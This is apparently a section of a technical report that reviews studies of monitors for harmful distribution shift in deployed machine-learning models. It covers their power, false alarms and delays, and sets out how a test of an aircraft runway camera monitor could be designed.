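*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) tested three detection methods on a natural shift, in chest X-rays from around the arrival of COVID-19, and on artificial changes in the mix of patients. Detection depended heavily on the sample size and on which patient features changed.

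### Thousands of shifts without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) tested one monitor on several thousand simulated shifts and then on real census data. The monitor adapts the harm-based method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to systems whose correct labels arrive too late to be useful. A second model learns to predict how large the main model's error will be on each input. The designer uses labelled calibration data to choose two thresholds, one above which an error counts as high and one above which a predicted error is flagged. The chosen pair catches as many high-error cases as possible while keeping the share of wrongly flagged cases below a limit, such as 20%. After deployment, the monitor alerts if the share of flagged cases rises clearly above the share flagged in the calibration data.

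The monitor can work even when the second model predicts errors poorly. In tests on tabular data, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but the monitor still flagged between 40% and 90% of high-error cases.

For the simulated shifts, the researchers used data on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They removed most examples of some subgroup from the training data, such as 80% of the cases above the median of one feature, trained the main model on the rest, and then gradually brought the missing cases back. This produced 7,273 shifts, but each split was repeated up to 50 times, so there may be closer to 150 different splits (own arithmetic). The monitor had a power of 83%, and 11% of its alerts were false. A simpler version, which tracked the average predicted error, had a power of 67%, and 41% of its alerts were false.

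In the census test, models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Amoukou and colleagues trained a separate model for each US state and Puerto Rico on 2014 data, then applied it to the other 50 places in each of five years. The share of harmful shifts that the monitor detected fell to 48%, though only 1.9% of its alerts were false. The simpler version detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

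The two tests defined harm differently, so their results do not show that natural shifts are harder to detect. In the simulations, a shift counted as harmful only if the same monitor raised an alert when given the true errors. By that rule, 2,971 of the 7,273 shifts were harmful. The 83% is therefore the share of the labelled monitor's detections that the label-free monitor also made, and it leaves out any harmful shifts that both missed. In the census test, every rise in the error rate counted as harm, however small. A rise of a tenth of a percentage point would count as a miss if the monitor raised no alert, although no monitor could reliably detect so small a rise in a few thousand observations.

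The simulations may also have been easier because the second model could learn from labelled examples of the removed subgroup, where the main model would fail. Amoukou and colleagues describe removing the subgroup only from the main model's training data, which would have left it in the calibration data. A model trained in Ohio has no such examples from Texas. People with the same job and education probably also earn different amounts in different states, and a monitor of inputs can't detect that kind of change. The 48% figure seems the better guide to how the monitor would do in a new place.

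### An assumption that held half the time

The false-alarm proof for this monitor assumes that inputs flagged wrongly, meaning those the main model handles well, never make up a larger share of the data after deployment than before. Amoukou and colleagues checked this with the true labels and found that it held in only about half of the cases, in both the simulations and the census data.

The excess was often below one percentage point, which probably did little harm because the monitor subtracts margins for chance before it alerts. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 5% allowance for error in each of two margins, the share of flagged cases has to rise by 8.6 percentage points before an alert is likely, however long the monitor runs (own arithmetic). The same margins explain some of the misses, since a shift that raises the share by five points would usually go unreported.

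The researchers note that subtracting the excess would restore the proof, but an operator without labels doesn't know how large the excess is. A shift towards cases that only look difficult could make it much larger than in these tests. The low rate of false alerts in the census test is therefore an observed frequency, with the same weakness as a record without misses.

### Power and sample size

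In another test on the health data, Amoukou and colleagues compared their monitor with Detectron, an earlier method that trains a classifier to disagree with the deployed one on new data. They generated 10,200 shifts, all beginning at observation 1,300 or later.

| Observations in total | Observations after 1,300 | Power, Amoukou and colleagues | Power, Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 700 | 40% | 96% |
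| 3,000 | 1,700 | 63% | 98% |
| 3,500 | 2,200 | 67% | 98% |
| 8,593 | 7,293 | 74% | 98% |

The last 5,000 observations raised power by only seven percentage points, so many of the remaining shifts would probably stay undetected for a very long time.

Detectron had 98% power to detect shifts, but it also raised an alert in 1,493 of 1,700 trials (88%) on the first 1,000 observations, where nothing had changed. Its power is therefore only ten points higher than its false alarm rate (own arithmetic). Comparing the two methods on miss rates alone would put Detectron far ahead, which is the wrong ranking for most uses. Amoukou and colleagues chose the test conditions and used far more data per batch than Detectron needs, so the results are weaker evidence of how it performs in the setting it was designed for.

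### A few labels at each step

An operator who can check a small number of cases can avoid the assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* describes a monitor that receives one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. Another model guesses labels for all of them. The monitor estimates the error rate from the guessed labels on the unlabelled cases, then corrects it by the difference between the true and guessed error rates on the labelled ones. For example, if the guesses imply an error rate of 8% on the unlabelled cases and 7% on the labelled ones, but the true rate on the labelled ones is 12%, the corrected estimate is 8% + (12% − 7%) = 13% (own example). Bad guesses make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

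One test added increasing noise to photographs. The running average of the loss crossed its limit at step 600. The new monitor alerted at about step 760 on average, and a monitor that used only the labelled cases alerted at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels, which relies on an assumption similar to the one that held half the time in the work of Amoukou and colleagues, never alerted.

A second test used a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered multiple-choice and other factual questions. From step 200, the researchers made the questions harder by selecting ones that a different model had answered wrongly. The running average crossed its limit at step 280, and the alerts came at about step 500 with the guessed labels and 530 without them. A better source of guesses helped more than any adjustment to the method. The average alert came at step 528 with guesses from a 3-billion-parameter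 model and at step 461 with guesses from GPT-4.1. These averages fell to 509 and 450 when the monitor could adjust how heavily it weighted the guesses.

These delays are for a generous total false-alarm allowance of 25%, and a stricter one would make them longer. They also depend on when the shift came. The monitor tracks the average loss since deployment, so a long period of low loss offsets a recent rise. In the language-model test, 80 bad steps after 200 good ones were enough to push the average over the limit. After 2,000 good steps, it would take 800 bad ones (own arithmetic), and the monitor would have nothing to detect until then.

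### Shifts that come late

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that tracks the current expected loss instead of the average since deployment. At every step, the monitor bets that the next loss will exceed a limit ε, and it alerts when its winnings pass a threshold. It needs the correct label soon after each decision, but makes no assumption about the form of the shift.

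Their analysis shows that the worst-case delay is proportional to the time before the violation and inversely proportional to how far the loss exceeds the limit. For example, suppose the limit is a 10% error rate, and the system makes no errors for 500 steps and then errs 20% of the time. The monitor places no bets while its estimate of the error rate is below 10%. An estimate based on all past data takes another 500 steps to reach 10%, while one based on only the last 50 steps takes about 25 (own arithmetic). Timans and colleagues used a window of 50 steps in two of their tests and 365 in the third. They warn that shorter windows increase the chance of a false alarm when the recent data are misleading.

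The tests varied the speed of the shift more than most studies do. In one test, photographs of house numbers either replaced the whole stream of CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles early on or increased their share in steps of five percentage points. In another, a classifier trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 had to label land use from 2013 to 2017. In the third, a model trained on data from a healthy ship turbine received data from the same kind of turbine as its compressor wore out.

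Each result came from 50 trials with a false-alarm limit of 10%. The betting monitor detected violations sooner than the other methods with a false-alarm guarantee. A plain running average often reacted earlier, but with too many false alarms. In the satellite data, the error rate fell slightly in the second year before rising sharply, a pattern that a designer might not have thought to simulate. But the satellite and turbine tests each repeat one history 50 times, so they can't measure how often the monitor would be too late for some other turbine.

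### Narrow and broad measures

All of these monitors track errors or predicted errors. A monitor of text or images first has to turn each item into numbers, and how the designer chooses those numbers determines which shifts the monitor can detect. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. A measure aimed at one expected change detects it quickly but may miss others, while a general measure responds to more changes but more slowly.

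They compared several fixed measures with monitors that learn what to look for. After each observation, the learning monitor estimates when a change may have happened and trains a classifier to separate the data before and after that point. It then bets that the next observation will look more like the later data than 30 calibration examples do. Because the classifier never sees the calibration examples, the average time to a false alarm stays near or above its guaranteed minimum, and the guarantee becomes exact as the calibration set grows. One version works on numerical summaries of the text or image. Another uses yes/no questions generated by a language model, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.

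| Data | Change | Ordinary observations before it | Observations after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambience rise from 52% to 88% | 50 | 300 |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | 50 | 300 |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | 50 | 300 |
| Clinical notes | An AI scribe receives a software update | 100 | 150 |

On the reviews, the version with yes/no questions detected the shift fastest, and it was only slightly slower than an ideal monitor that knew exactly how the old and new reviews differed. A fixed measure aimed at ambience was slow, even though ambience was what had changed. It compared each review with a sentence about ambience, which was a poor way to find reviews that mention it. A designer can therefore predict the shift correctly and still choose a measure that barely responds to it.

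The last row comes from a real deployment of an AI scribe that drafts doctors' notes. Zhou and colleagues monitored how rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco edited the drafts in the 60 days before and after an update in February 2026. Every learning monitor detected the change much faster than every fixed one. This time the version with yes/no questions was not among the fastest, because the update changed the structure and length of the whole draft, which numerical summaries detected sooner than individual questions did. A combination of both approaches was first or second in every test, which is a good reason to combine them when nobody knows what will change.

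Doctors reported that the update had improved the notes. Whether an alert here is a success or a false alarm therefore depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect every shift or only harmful ones.

The study's average delay hides misses because it counts a run that ends without an alert as if the alert had come at the end. On the clinical notes, a monitor that alerts after 50 observations in two-thirds of runs and never alerts in the rest would have an average delay of 83 observations, the same as a monitor that always alerts after 83 (own arithmetic).

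The shifts also came early, when the monitors had been betting for only 20 or 25 ordinary observations. Before that, they only collected data, for the first 30 observations of each review or bird stream and the first 75 of each clinical stream. Each monitor had 30 or 100 runs per test, but the runs cover four changes, only one of which happened in practice.

### Choosing the shifts

The census experiment comes closest to sampling from a stated population, because all the states and years can be listed and a miss rate over that list has a clear meaning. Each model was tested on 250 datasets, but these came from only 50 places, and the same state in two successive years is nearly the same shift, so the datasets should not be counted as 250 independent trials. If the monitor had caught every shift, the upper bound on its miss rate for a random place would be 5.8%, compared with 1.2% if all 250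 datasets were independent (own arithmetic).

Most systems have no such list. For them, the best available check is to hold out whole kinds of shift, as Shafaei and colleagues did with outliers. A developer might tune a monitor on camera faults and then test it on weather. Tuning on light fog and testing on thick fog would not be enough, since a good result could come from having tuned on fog. With six kinds of shift, the developer can run the test six times, holding out a different kind each time.

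Testing a monitor on a kind of shift left out of its tuning shows whether its success depends on having been tuned for the right kind. It doesn't give a miss rate for the final monitor if the developer then tunes on all six kinds of shift, because nobody has tested that version on a new one. Ideally, someone outside the team would choose one more kind and keep it secret until the design is fixed.

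A test also needs streams without a shift, which should be as long and varied as the shifted ones. Detectron would have looked almost perfect if it had been tested only on shifted streams.

### Curves instead of single rates

A miss rate at one shift size leaves open where the monitor stops working. For the runway monitor of Luo and colleagues, the fog example gives a curve that needs no simulation. If 5% of mornings are foggy in the reference period and a share b afterwards, the best possible accuracy at picking the newer picture is

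0.5 + (b − 0.05)/2

The score tends to grow only above 62%, so fog has to reach 29% of mornings before a long delay would normally end in an alert. These results assume a perfect network and a fresh score (own arithmetic):

| Foggy mornings after the shift | Best accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 55% | An alert in at most 7% of cases, however long the wait |
| 25% | 60% | An alert in at most 46% of cases, however long the wait |
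| 35% | 65% | Typically an alert after about 154 runs |
| 45% | 70% | Typically an alert after about 58 runs |
| 65% | 80% | Typically an alert after about 26 runs |

A test only at 65% would show a monitor that works well. A test only at 15% would show one that is nearly useless.

The same applies to speed and onset time. A sensible grid for the tilted camera might use four angles, three speeds and four lengths of quiet time, for 48 combinations. With 100 trials per combination, or 4,800 in total, each estimate of power would be accurate to within about ten percentage points (own arithmetic). That is precise enough to find where on the grid the monitor stops working. All the original trials were at one corner of this grid, with a large shift and no quiet time.

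### Searching for misses

A grid covers only the combinations that someone thought of. If a simulator can produce the shifts, a search program can vary everything at once, including how many runs the shift affects and how long it lasts. The program should look for settings where the plane often leaves the runway and the monitor rarely alerts. This search should rediscover the confusing marking at a single exit and the dust cloud that lasts for six runs. It might also find problems that no one has found by calculation.

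Searches for missed shifts produce false leads. Suppose a search program tries 1,000 settings, with ten trials each, and the monitor's true power is 80% in every setting. By our calculation, about 33 settings would show five or fewer alerts by chance. The tester therefore has to repeat the worst settings with fresh random numbers before calling them blind spots.

A search produces a list of examples, which can't be turned into a miss rate because the program deliberately looked for failures. A long search that finds nothing is mildly reassuring, but only about shifts the simulator can represent.

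### Injecting shifts during operation

Tests before deployment can't show what state the monitor will be in after months of use. An operator can check this by feeding known shifts, such as darkened pictures, to a copy of the running monitor with its current score and network. If the live monitor received the pictures instead, it would train on them, and a false alert might ground the aircraft.

An operator can make the injected data either by editing real pictures, for example by darkening or tilting them, or by changing the mix of real, unedited ones, for example by drawing mostly foggy pictures from the archive. Zhou and colleagues used the second method to produce their shifts in bird photographs. Changing the mix avoids traces of editing that a network might learn to recognise, but it works only for conditions that the archive already contains.

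If the operator injects one randomly chosen shift a week and the monitor catches all of them for 59 weeks, the result is a 5% bound on its miss rate for that set of shifts. This assumes the miss rate stays constant over those weeks, and a redesign would restart the count. If alerts from the copy go to the people who handle real ones, the injections also test whether anyone reads them, since an unread alert can also lead to a miss.

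### The aircraft test, planned again

Luo and colleagues tested one sunset and one tilted camera in simulation, with 100 trials of each. A new test in a similar simulator could support a much broader claim with perhaps ten times the effort. The following plan and its numbers are this report's own.

The first step is to change the monitor, because the published score falls so far during ordinary runs that after 200 of them its nightfall alert would probably come too late. Dividing the starting score among possible start times, as Liu and colleagues propose, would fix most of this. After 1,000 ordinary runs, a network that is right 90% of the time would then typically trigger an alert about 57 runs after the shift, well before the plane starts to fail at about run 96. The reference pictures should also cover a full year of daytime weather, because otherwise the first snow may trigger an alert.

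The testers next draw shifts from two populations. They choose evenings at random from ten years of the airport's weather records, which contain about 3,650 evenings. They draw camera faults from the airline's maintenance log, which, if it is thorough, lists every fault over the same period. Each trial starts with a random number of quiet runs between 0 and 1,000.

An evening counts as a miss if the monitor raises no alert before the plane has left the runway in five of ten consecutive runs. This deadline can't work for faults, because a badly knocked camera may send the plane off the runway at once, and the monitor needs at least 42 runs to raise an alert after 1,000 quiet ones. The deadline for faults is therefore 100 runs. The alert then serves as a call for maintenance, and another safeguard has to stop the plane.

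The testers want 95% confidence that both bounds hold, so they allot half of the 5% chance of error to each. For a 1% bound on missed evenings, 368 evenings without a miss are enough. But even a very good monitor, one that misses one evening in 1,000, would have a 31% chance of failing that test. Running 555 evenings and allowing one miss supports the same bound and cuts that chance to 11%. The testers must choose between the two plans before they start. For a 5% bound on missed faults, 72 faults without a miss are enough.

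They also run 555 periods of the same length without a shift, the grid of camera angles, and a search for harmful shifts that the monitor misses. If everything went well, they could write:

> In simulation, this version of the monitor misses at most 1% of evenings like those in the airport's weather records for the past ten years, and at most 5% of camera faults like those in the maintenance log. Both bounds hold jointly with 95% confidence, after up to 1,000 quiet runs. For evenings, a miss means that the monitor gives no alert before the plane has left the runway in five of ten consecutive runs. For faults, it means that the monitor gives no alert within 100 runs. We attach the number of false alarms in 555 periods without a shift, the monitor's power to detect smaller and slower camera tilts, and a list of harmful shifts that it usually misses. We make no claim about changes that appear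 in neither record.

The bound for faults is the weaker of the two, partly because of the number and partly because a log contains only the faults that somebody noticed. Unnoticed faults are probably subtler, and a monitor is more likely to miss them too.
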